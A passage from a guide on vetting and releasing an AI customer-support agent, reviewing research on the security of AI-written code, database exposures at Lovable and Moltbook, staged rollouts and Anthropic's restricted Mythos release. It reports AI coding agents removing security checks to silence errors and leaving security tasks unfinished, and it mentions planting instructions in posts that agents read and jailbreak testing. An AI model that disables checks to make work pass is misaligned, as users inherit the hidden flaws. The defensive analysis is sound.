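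These results are useful for choosing between the six products, but not for answering the question about launch speed. The tests measure what an agent does when asked to carry out an attack, and an agent can refuse every such request even if its login check is broken. All six products also belong to the OpenClaw family, so the tests include no independently developed product that launched more slowly for comparison. Wang and colleagues did not record how long each team worked before launch or what it reviewed.

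A code audit comes closer to allowing a fair comparison. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises one by the security company Trail of Bits, which used AI tools and had its experts check the findings. The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The maintainers fixed all those that needed action, in both the current and long-term support versions. But the audit came after months of repairs, and there is no way to tell whether 24 is high or low until the same auditors put the same effort into other products.

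A study that could answer the question might work like this:

1. Choose perhaps 20 agent products with similar abilities, such as running commands and reading messages. Record how long each team worked before its first public release, and separately what security review it did in that time.
2. Obtain the first public version of each product and the version from six months later. The first shows what the launch put in users' hands, and the second shows how much the team repaired.
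3. Give two independent audit teams the same tools and the same number of hours for every version. Hide the products' names and histories as far as possible.
4. Apply one definition of a vulnerability and one severity scale to all the findings. Count repeated mistakes both separately and as one, since OpenClaw's 13 identity flaws had a single cause.
5. Compare the number of flaws per 100,000 lines of code at each level of severity. Report the number of users separately.

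Two teams are necessary because every audit misses something. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws in a product, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, the total is

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

The teams found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. This method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The comparison between fast and slow products would still be fair if this error were similar for both.

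The study would need the cooperation of companies with closed code, and those that agreed might be the more careful ones. Researchers also couldn't assign launch dates at random, so team experience might explain some of the difference. Recording pre-launch reviews would help separate the effect of launching quickly from the effect of skipping review, which people often confuse. If quickly launched products had more flaws overall, but no more than slower products that had received the same review, the missing review would be the likelier cause.

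## Whether code written quickly with AI has more flaws

AI coding tools let two or three people launch a platform before anyone has read its code. They describe what they want, an AI agent writes thousands of lines, and they check the result by clicking through it. When AI does nearly all of the programming, developers call it "vibe coding". The rise in recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 can't show whether such code is worse, because AI tools also find more flaws. The research on release frequency can't show this either, because it did not separate AI-written code from the rest. Studies that compare similar projects or programmers with and without AI provide better evidence.

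### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. A project counted as an adopter from the day its developers first saved a Cursor settings file. The study compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file, used the same main programming language and had been similarly active in the preceding months.

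They then compared how the two groups changed over time. If warnings rose by 40% in the adopting projects and by 10% in the others, they would attribute only the extra rise to Cursor. This is fair if both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor, and their trends before adoption were consistent with that.

| Measure | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added in the first month | Roughly three to five times as many |
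| Lines added per month, on average after adoption | 28.6% more |
| Number of saved changes | No significant difference |
| Warnings from a code scanner | 30.3% more |
| Complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | 41.6% more |

The gain in speed disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

The 30% figure refers to warnings rather than confirmed vulnerabilities, and it covers reliability, maintenance and security problems together. The scanner, SonarQube, inspects code without running it. Some of its warnings are false alarms, and many others would be no use to an attacker. Such scanners also miss real flaws, as two did in the tests on OpenClaw's code.

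Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. When He and colleagues controlled for project size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. The code was harder to follow but may not have had more problems per line, although users of a larger program still face more problems in total.

A settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor but doesn't show how much of the code it wrote. At least some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools too, so the study measures what Cursor added to the ordinary practice of the time. The Cursor adopters may also have been unusually organised, since they all had saved settings files for AI agents, which *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links to a smaller loss of quality. Later agents that propose whole changes on their own may bring less speed than their makers promise, since *AI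 IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found large early gains only in projects that had not visibly used an AI tool before.

### Experiments with programmers

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 159 developers to build part of a website where users log in and save links. They assigned one group to work without AI, one to use the free version of Google's Gemini, and one to use the paid version. They told all the developers to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working programs for five common vulnerabilities.

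| Vulnerability | What an attacker can do | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | Recover passwords from a stolen database | 40.4% | 18.7% |
| SQL injection | Run their own database commands | 21% | 10.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another user's browser | 79% | 75.5% |
| Cross-site request forgery | Make a user's browser send unwanted requests | 96% | 94.5% |
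| Improper input validation | Submit data that the program should refuse | 83% | 84% |

Programs written without AI avoided an average of 1.81 of the five vulnerabilities, compared with 2.07 for those written with free Gemini and 2.26 for those written with paid Gemini. The differences favoured AI but were not statistically significant. More experienced programmers avoided more of the vulnerabilities. The three groups took about the same time, so the experiment tested the effect of AI assistance but not of faster coding.

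Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, saved time in a study of 44 professional developers. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had each developer do one Java task with Copilot and another without it. In the harder task, which involved access to a user's Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, in an average of 23 minutes. Without it, 10 of 22 succeeded, in an average of 62 minutes.

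None of the programs in either task was fully secure, and Copilot made no significant difference to security. But in the harder task, it doubled the number of insecure programs that worked well enough to launch. The developers rated only three of the 44 programs written with Copilot as insecure, and only eight of the 44 written without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Mousavi and colleagues describe one in which programmers wrote less secure code with AI, one in which AI increased critical flaws by at most 10%, and one in which it improved security only on harder problems. These studies used different tasks, programmers and models, and many of the models are now old. They give little reason to expect a large effect in either direction when a programmer uses AI for a short task.

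### Large comparisons of human and AI code

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions (small units of a program). In each pair, people wrote one function for an open-source project, and an AI model wrote the other from the description that accompanied the human version. In Python and Java, the AI functions had more security findings, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human functions had more of the severe memory flaws.

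The AI models and the human programmers did not have quite the same task. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) raise this objection to an earlier version of the study, because the models worked from descriptions that the original programmers had not been given. The AI functions were also about half as long as the human ones, and some of the missing code may have handled errors.

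Most of the models were old by 2026, so Improta and colleagues also tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. About a third of its answers had security findings. The researchers chose these tasks because earlier code for them had problems, so the figure does not show how often the model writes insecure code in general.

AI-generated code that developers have accepted into real projects compares better with human code. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They compared the code under those comments with code of similar length written in the same projects before the first known use of AI there. On more than 50 measures, the differences between AI and human code were much smaller than earlier studies had found. Differences in security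 depended on the programming language.

The first study examined code that models produced, while the second examined code that developers kept, so people may have rejected or repaired some bad AI code before saving it. However, developers who label their AI code may be more careful than most, and the two studies differ in their models and tasks.

### Tests for known flaws

Veracode, which sells security testing, tests models directly by giving them 80 short coding tasks that each have a secure and an insecure solution. In its first report, the models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). A year later, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reported an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, so the failure rate had barely changed, at 44%.

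An average that includes old models changes slowly, so the 11 models that Veracode added in summer 2026 are more informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 68%, which was clearly above average. But six of the 11 scored only 50–53%, so newer models are not reliably more secure. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that models built for programming did no better than general ones. The type of flaw matters more than the choice of model. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a pass rate of just 15% for cross-site scripting.

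Suppose a product has five parts like the tasks in this test, and the model's mistakes are independent. With a pass rate of 56%, the chance that all five parts are secure is 0.56^5, or about 6%. With GPT-5.5's 68%, it is 0.68^5, or about 15%. Even with the better model, the team would still need to check the code.

Veracode chose the tasks, and it benefits commercially if buyers believe that AI code needs testing. The tasks involved a choice between secure and insecure methods, which most code does not, so the 44% failure rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary file is flawed. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files labelled as AI-written, which found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. Veracode's results also can't show that AI does worse than human programmers without human scores on the same tasks.

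In a small academic test reported in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for scripts to automate office work. They found an exploitable vulnerability in every script, and they advise organisations to focus less on which tool to trust and more on whether to use AI-generated code without review.

### Missing access rules at Lovable and Moltbook

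Lovable builds web applications from a customer's written description. Many of these applications store their data with Supabase, which hosts databases that a web page can query directly. The page contains a key that any visitor can see. This is safe if the database has row-level security, rules that set which rows each visitor may read or change. Without the right rules, a visitor can edit the page's request and get a whole table.

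On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer found that he could do this on a site built with Lovable. He and a colleague then wrote a program to test the applications in Lovable's public showcase. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, reports inadequate rules in 170 of 1,645 applications:

170 ÷ 1,645 ≈ 10.3%.

The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services. The program scanned only home pages and did not log in, so the true share was probably higher. Palmer worked for Replit, which also offers AI tools for building applications, so he had an interest in the result. But an engineer at Palantir independently found the same problem.

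Lovable added a security scanner in April, but Palmer says it checked only whether a rule existed, not whether the rule was correct. In May he tested the first site again. Logged-in users now faced restrictions, but he could avoid them by deleting the login information from his request. He could also add a record marked as paid without paying.

Lovable and Palmer disagree about who was responsible. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) records a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to insufficient default rules. Customers do control their own databases, but many choose Lovable because they can't program, and they would not know that the rules exist. A Lovable employee maintained the site that Palmer tested twice, which also weakens the company's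 argument. Lovable was in the best position to prevent the problem for everyone by generating strict rules from the start. The case also shows that a CVE count can reveal little, since one CVE number covers all 170 applications.

The same kind of mistake exposed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in late January 2026. Its founder wrote that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at the security company Wiz found a Supabase key in the site's code within minutes. The database had no row-level security, so anyone could use the key to read and change its contents. The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys for other services. An attacker could also have put instructions in a post for thousands of agents to read.

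Moltbook's founder was responsible for the rules, since Supabase intends its public keys to be visible. He responded quickly. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the last repair was complete at 01:00 the next day. After the first two repairs, the researchers found that they could still edit posts, and then that more tables were open. Fortune (2026) quotes a Wiz researcher who had seen the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

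Neither case shows that a person would have set the rules correctly. DeepSeek also left a database open, and there is no evidence that AI caused that mistake. Both cases do show that a simple test could easily have found the problem. Before connecting any such application to its orders, the retailer should have a developer log out, repeat the page's database requests and try to read or change another customer's data.

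A broader audit, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), found many more kinds of flaw in 200 public web applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. It confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, two thirds of them of high or critical severity, and 182 of the applications (91%) had at least one. The sample came from a larger collection in which the median time from the first saved change to the last was 8.4 days.

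The researchers also looked for the cause of each vulnerability. Three of the causes look like haste:

- The agent designed something for a demonstration and never made it secure (174 vulnerabilities).
- It removed a security check to make an error go away (100).
- It left a note to finish a security task later, and nobody did (50).

Together these account for 324 of the 1,186, or about 27%. A larger group, 63%, arose because the agent or the user did not know what security the application needed. More time would help with these only if someone who did know spent it reviewing the code. The study included no comparable applications written by people, so the 91% does not measure the effect of AI.

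### AI as a reviewer

The same tools can find many of these flaws. Deng and colleagues used two AI coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, to audit every application. The agents reported 2,125 distinct possible flaws, and further tests and two human reviewers confirmed 56% of them. Two outside experts then audited 20 of the applications by hand and found nothing that the process had missed. The audits took 128 hours of computing, or about 39 minutes per application. A team that spends eight days on a product has time for such an audit, but it also needs someone who can recognise the false alarms.

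Asking an AI to make its code more secure can also help. Mousavi and colleagues returned to their participants' conversations with Copilot and asked it to improve the code "based on security best practices". It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42% of the programs that failed to check a server's name, but it did not mention three of the flaws in the Gmail task. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, so a current one may do better. Only two of the 44 developers had clearly raised security with Copilot on their own.

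Critics of AI code also lack a reliable baseline of human-written code to compare it with. In the Gemini experiment, 96% of the programs written without AI were vulnerable to request forgery. New code written entirely by people is also becoming hard to collect. Jost and colleagues had to exclude seven people from the group without AI because they had used AI.

### Separating speed, AI authorship and review

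A vibe-coded product usually differs from an older one in three ways: AI wrote it, the team finished it quickly, and few people read the code. The studies only partly separate the effects of these differences.

| Evidence | Did AI use speed up the work? | What is known about review |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes, for two months | Not measured |
| Jost and colleagues | No | Developers checked their own work |
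| Mousavi and colleagues | Yes | Few developers asked about security |
| Improta and colleagues | Not measured | Nobody corrected the AI code before the test |
| Mao and colleagues | Not measured | Developers had accepted the code into their projects |
| Deng and colleagues | No comparison | Probably little before launch |

The experiments suggest that AI assistance alone makes little difference to the security of code written for a short task, whether or not it saves time. No study here varies the amount of review while keeping the author and schedule the same. The case for review therefore rests on indirect evidence: the flaws that later checks found, and Thompson's earlier study, which linked unreviewed changes to slightly more security problems.

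Even if AI code has no more flaws per line, a team may produce more of it than its reviewers can check. Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines a month, with one serious flaw per 1,000 lines. Its reviewers can read 10,000 lines a month and catch half the flaws in what they read, so five of the 10 flaws reach users. With AI, the team writes 30,000 lines of the same quality, which contain 30 flaws. The reviewers still read 10,000 lines and catch five flaws, so 25 reach users, five times as many as before.

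If an AI reviewer first removed half the flaws from all 30,000 lines, 15 would remain. The human reviewers would then catch two or three of these, leaving 12 or 13. (All these rates are invented.) The retailer should therefore ask a supplier how much code it added in the last few months, how much of that a person read, and what any automated review found.

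## Releasing in stages and checking again

The retailer can ask a supplier how much of its code a person has read, but it will rarely get complete answers to all its questions before the launch date. Even complete answers would leave gaps, since no test can rule out a backdoor and scanners miss disguised skills. The retailer therefore has to decide whether to release the agent based on incomplete vetting. It can reduce the damage from a missed flaw by limiting what the agent can access, starting with few users, setting conditions for expansion, and preparing to withdraw the agent.

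### Stages for the support agent

This invented plan takes the support agent from a trial without customers to full release.

| Stage | Customers | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run, two weeks | None, because staff answer every message | Draft replies and propose refunds | Staff have read 1,000 drafts and explained every unexpected tool call |
| Pilot, months 1 and 2 | 100 | Reply to customers; a person approves each refund | Testers have spent 80 hours attacking the agent, and no serious flaw is open |
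| Pilot, month 3 | The same 100 | Pay refunds of up to €50 itself | No refund has gone to the wrong person, and staff have rehearsed a withdrawal |
| Full release | 2,000 | The same | Reviews continue |

After the pilot begins, each step changes either what the agent may do or how many customers use it, but not both, so the team can more easily tell which change caused a new problem. The pilot group should resemble the full group. If all 100 customers in it write in English, for example, the pilot won't test the translation model.

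The team should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before the pilot starts, because a failure is easier to excuse once a launch date is close. It also needs conditions for returning to an earlier stage. For example, one refund to the wrong customer could return the agent to the stage where a person approves each payment.

### What a smaller launch saves

Suppose two serious flaws come to light each month for three months. Attackers can use each one for five days before the team fixes it, and no two are open at the same time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) That makes 6 × 5 = 30 days of exposure. A user-day is one customer exposed for one day:

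- Full launch: 2,000 × 30 = 60,000 user-days.
- Pilot: 100 × 30 = 3,000 user-days.

The pilot avoids 57,000 user-days of exposure, but it delays 171,000 user-days of benefit because 1,900 customers wait 90 days for the agent.

To compare the two, the retailer has to put a value on each. If a day's access to the agent is worth €0.20 per customer, the delay costs €34,200. If attackers cause one loss for every 1,000 exposed user-days, the pilot prevents 57 losses. It is then worthwhile if the average loss is more than

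€34,200 ÷ 57 = €600.

With the €50 limit on refunds, the average loss might be €100, and the pilot would cost more than it saved. If the agent could read every customer's payment details, the average loss might be €2,000, and the pilot would save about €80,000 after subtracting the cost of the delay. Limiting the agent's access can therefore matter more than limiting the number of users, and it doesn't make anyone wait. The calculation treats losses as proportional to the number of users, so it understates the danger of a flaw that exposes the whole customer database at once.

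It also assumes that somebody finds the flaws during the pilot. If nobody looks, all six are still there when the other 1,900 customers join. All 2,000 people are then exposed for the full 60,000 user-days before the flaws are found, and the retailer has delayed the benefit for nothing. Some flaws can stay hidden for many years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that its AI model found in the operating system OpenBSD after 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

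If 100 customers in a pilot each send the agent one message a day for 90 days, it receives 9,000 messages. A fault that appears at random in one message in 10,000 would have about a 59% chance of showing up at least once (1 − 0.9999^9,000). Ordinary use would probably not reveal a flaw that needs a carefully written attack, so the pilot also needs testers who try to break the agent.

### How well staged rollouts and bug bounties work

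Large software companies routinely release changes to a few machines first. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares those machines with unchanged ones and, in most cases, automatically restores the old version if the new one does worse. The paper reports that the system prevents a "significant number" of serious incidents a year from changes that had passed every earlier test, but gives no count. The system watches for signs such as crashes, errors and overloaded processors. A flaw that shows one customer another's order may cause none of these, so Meta's experience is better evidence about reliability than about security.

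There is less evidence on AI systems. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that few researchers have formally studied staged releases of models whose input data keeps changing. In simulated upgrades of robot-like agents, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that isolated tests caught 60% of the faults detected. The other 40% appeared only when the new version ran alongside the live one, as in the retailer's shadow run.

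A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) examined how often different people found the same flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. The results suggest that flaws are easier to find in development versions, and that developers fix many of the easy ones before the stable release. This supports paying for reports during the pilot.

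A small retailer's bug bounty may not attract the researchers who study famous browsers, so the retailer may do better to hire two testers for a fixed number of hours. A bounty that turns up nothing is also weak evidence of safety unless the retailer knows how many people tried and for how long.

### A release checklist

Each item on the checklist needs evidence that another person can inspect.

| Item | Evidence | Sign of a check done only on paper |
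|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A dated list generated from the running servers | It omits a package that is plainly installed |
| Models, packages and add-ons | The reviewer's notes, and hashes that match the files in use | The notes describe an older version |
| Access limits | Logs of refused attempts to pay €51 and to open another customer's order | A screenshot of the settings, with no attempt to break them |
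| Exposed systems | A full port scan from outside, less than a week old | The scan covered only the test server |
| Attack tests | The messages tried, the tool calls that followed, and the repairs | Nobody recorded a single failure |
| Monitoring | A test alarm, and the name of the person who answered it | The alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads |
| Withdrawal | The time it took to switch off the agent and replace a key in a rehearsal | The plan names someone who has left |
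| Known problems | Each open flaw, with an owner and a deadline | The list is empty |

One named person, who is not responsible for meeting the launch date, should have the power to refuse the release. Anyone who overrules a refusal should explain why in a signed statement. If the named person has approved 30 releases without delaying one or asking for a change, the approval may be a formality.

The written decision should fit on a page or two. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on releasing AI models, recommends that a release memo give the evidence behind each estimate and state what would reopen the decision. The retailer, for example, could reopen its decision if someone finds a new way to make the agent pay a refund.

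Even genuine checks can measure the wrong thing. KL and colleagues found that teams used to claim their checks were good with little evidence, and that most never changed the default check. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a reviewer scored recordings from an AI product's pre-release channel. During one decline, the reviewer's average score for overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9, while the scores on a nine-part technical checklist barely moved. The decline never reached the public version, though there is no record of whether the reviews or the engineers' tests prompted the repair. Somebody at the retailer should therefore read whole conversations as well as the scores.

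### The staged release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied staged access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. This restriction was meant to protect people who would never use the model, whereas the retailer's pilot limits harm to its own customers.

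| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others | Selected organisations, defensive work only |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once approved | Each had to meet security requirements first |
| 9 June | The public (Claude Fable 5); selected partners (Claude Mythos 5) | Filters on Fable 5 that send risky requests to a weaker model |
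| 12 June | Nobody, for either June model | Withdrawal after a US government order |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5); some US organisations (Mythos 5) | An additional filter on Fable 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

In April, Anthropic said that a general release would require safeguards able to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, but it set no measurable threshold. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that it had not yet built such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it declared its safeguards strong enough and released Fable 5. Axios noted that access had expanded from a handful of organisations to the public in less than three months.

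Anthropic reported that external testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Without a published threshold, outsiders could not judge whether these results met the April condition.

Members of a private chat group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was. They reportedly had not used it for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later. A security executive estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use the model. A pilot's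 access list should therefore count people and contractors as well as organisations.

Outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview support part of Anthropic's case for caution. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear, because Anthropic provided up to $100 million in free use, and weaker models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

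The main outside study of the effect on security, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), compared firms that had access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. Firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

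However, the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share halves even though the disclosures prevented no attacks. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, and the Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

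Mosk also found a side effect. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. A company that relies on a bug bounty may lose or gain researchers for reasons unrelated to its own security.

The backlog of repairs looks much worse for open-source software, although critics and Anthropic use different counts. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, while Anthropic (2026) reports more of the steps between a finding and a fix.

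| Open-source findings at 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched after the report | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's comparison gives a repair rate of about 0.6%, but it includes tens of thousands of findings that no maintainer had received. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or about 12%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found a similar mismatch between Anthropic's two counts of fixes in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and repaired in their own products.

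The 94.2% confirmation rate also calls for caution. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. Garrity found that the model rated 91.5% of a set of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail.

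A head start helps less when flaws are found faster than people can fix them. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The retailer should therefore plan its testers' hours and its developers' repair time together.

Limiting access to a small closed group leaves out many defenders. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues for verified access instead, and cites an OpenAI programme that checks the identity of security workers and has grown to thousands of people. Anthropic moved in this direction in October, with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

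### Changes that call for a new review

An approval covers the version, access and use that the team examined. Any of these changes should reopen it:

- a new version of a model, package or add-on, since harmless add-ons have turned malicious after approval
- a new tool, a wider key or a higher refund limit
- a new source of help articles or training data
- a new owner or maintainer of a component
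- a supplier's incident, or a security advisory for a part in the inventory
- new storage terms, subcontractors or locations at a hosted service
- a much larger or different group of users.

The amount of review can depend on the change. A package update needs the usual three-day wait and a comparison with the old version, while a tool that can change delivery addresses should go back to the pilot group.

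Changes in terms are easy to miss because the software stays the same. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day storage of all business customers' traffic on models of that class to help detect attacks. A retailer that had promised its customers immediate deletion would have had to change that promise or avoid the model.

The retailer should also repeat the main checks every few months, even if it has changed nothing. KL and colleagues found that checks become less accurate as the services around them change. Engineers also stop investigating alarms that are often false. Over a year, Meta reduced its rate of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting teams test a new check on 30 days of past data before they used it.

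### Withdrawing a component

A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours. Three days after the June launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker public models could do the same.

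*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying it received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Willison, who was testing the model every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes later. He got an error message with an instruction to use an older model. The retailer should therefore have a fallback for its translation model, such as staff or a second provider that it has already vetted.

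Nobody can recall downloaded files in this way. If the retailer learns that a package or model is malicious, it has to find the copies itself:

1. **Stop its use.** Switch off the affected service, send customers to staff, and block the component in the internal registry so that no machine installs it again.
2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs and disks before anyone cleans them, because they may show what the attacker took.
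3. **Find every copy.** Start with the inventory, then search servers, laptops, build machines, container images and backups for the component's hash. Check old lock files and download logs as well, since a build machine may have run the component for a few minutes and then deleted it.
4. **Rebuild the machines that ran it.** Use a clean image from before the component arrived, since uninstalling it may not remove everything.
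5. **Replace the keys.** Do this from a clean machine.
6. **Look again after a week.** Repeat the search, in case a backup or an automatic installer has brought the component back.

The fifth step should cover every credential the component could read, even those it didn't need. For the inference server, that includes the order-database key, the translation provider's key and any cloud login stored on the machine. The retailer should start with credentials that can create others, such as administrator and publishing accounts, because an attacker could use them to get new keys after the retailer replaced the rest. The retailer should then end all open sessions and confirm that each old key no longer works. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a leaked key that nobody had revoked.

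The withdrawal plan should list the people to notify, with telephone numbers that staff can reach if the company's own systems are down:

| Whom to notify | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run or use the agent | At once | What to switch off, and what to tell customers |
| The payment company and other services whose keys leaked | At once | Which keys to block, and from what time to check for misuse |
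| The component's maker and the registry | The same day | The version, its hash and the evidence |
| The data-protection regulator | Usually within the GDPR's 72 hours | What data and how many people the breach affects |
| Affected customers | Without undue delay if the risk to them is high | What happened, and how to protect themselves |

A customer who clicked on a false refund link needs a warning before the investigation ends. In its first message, the retailer can give the confirmed facts and the time of the next update. If the component was vulnerable but not malicious, and the logs show no sign that anyone used the flaw, the retailer may only need to install the fix and tell the staff involved.
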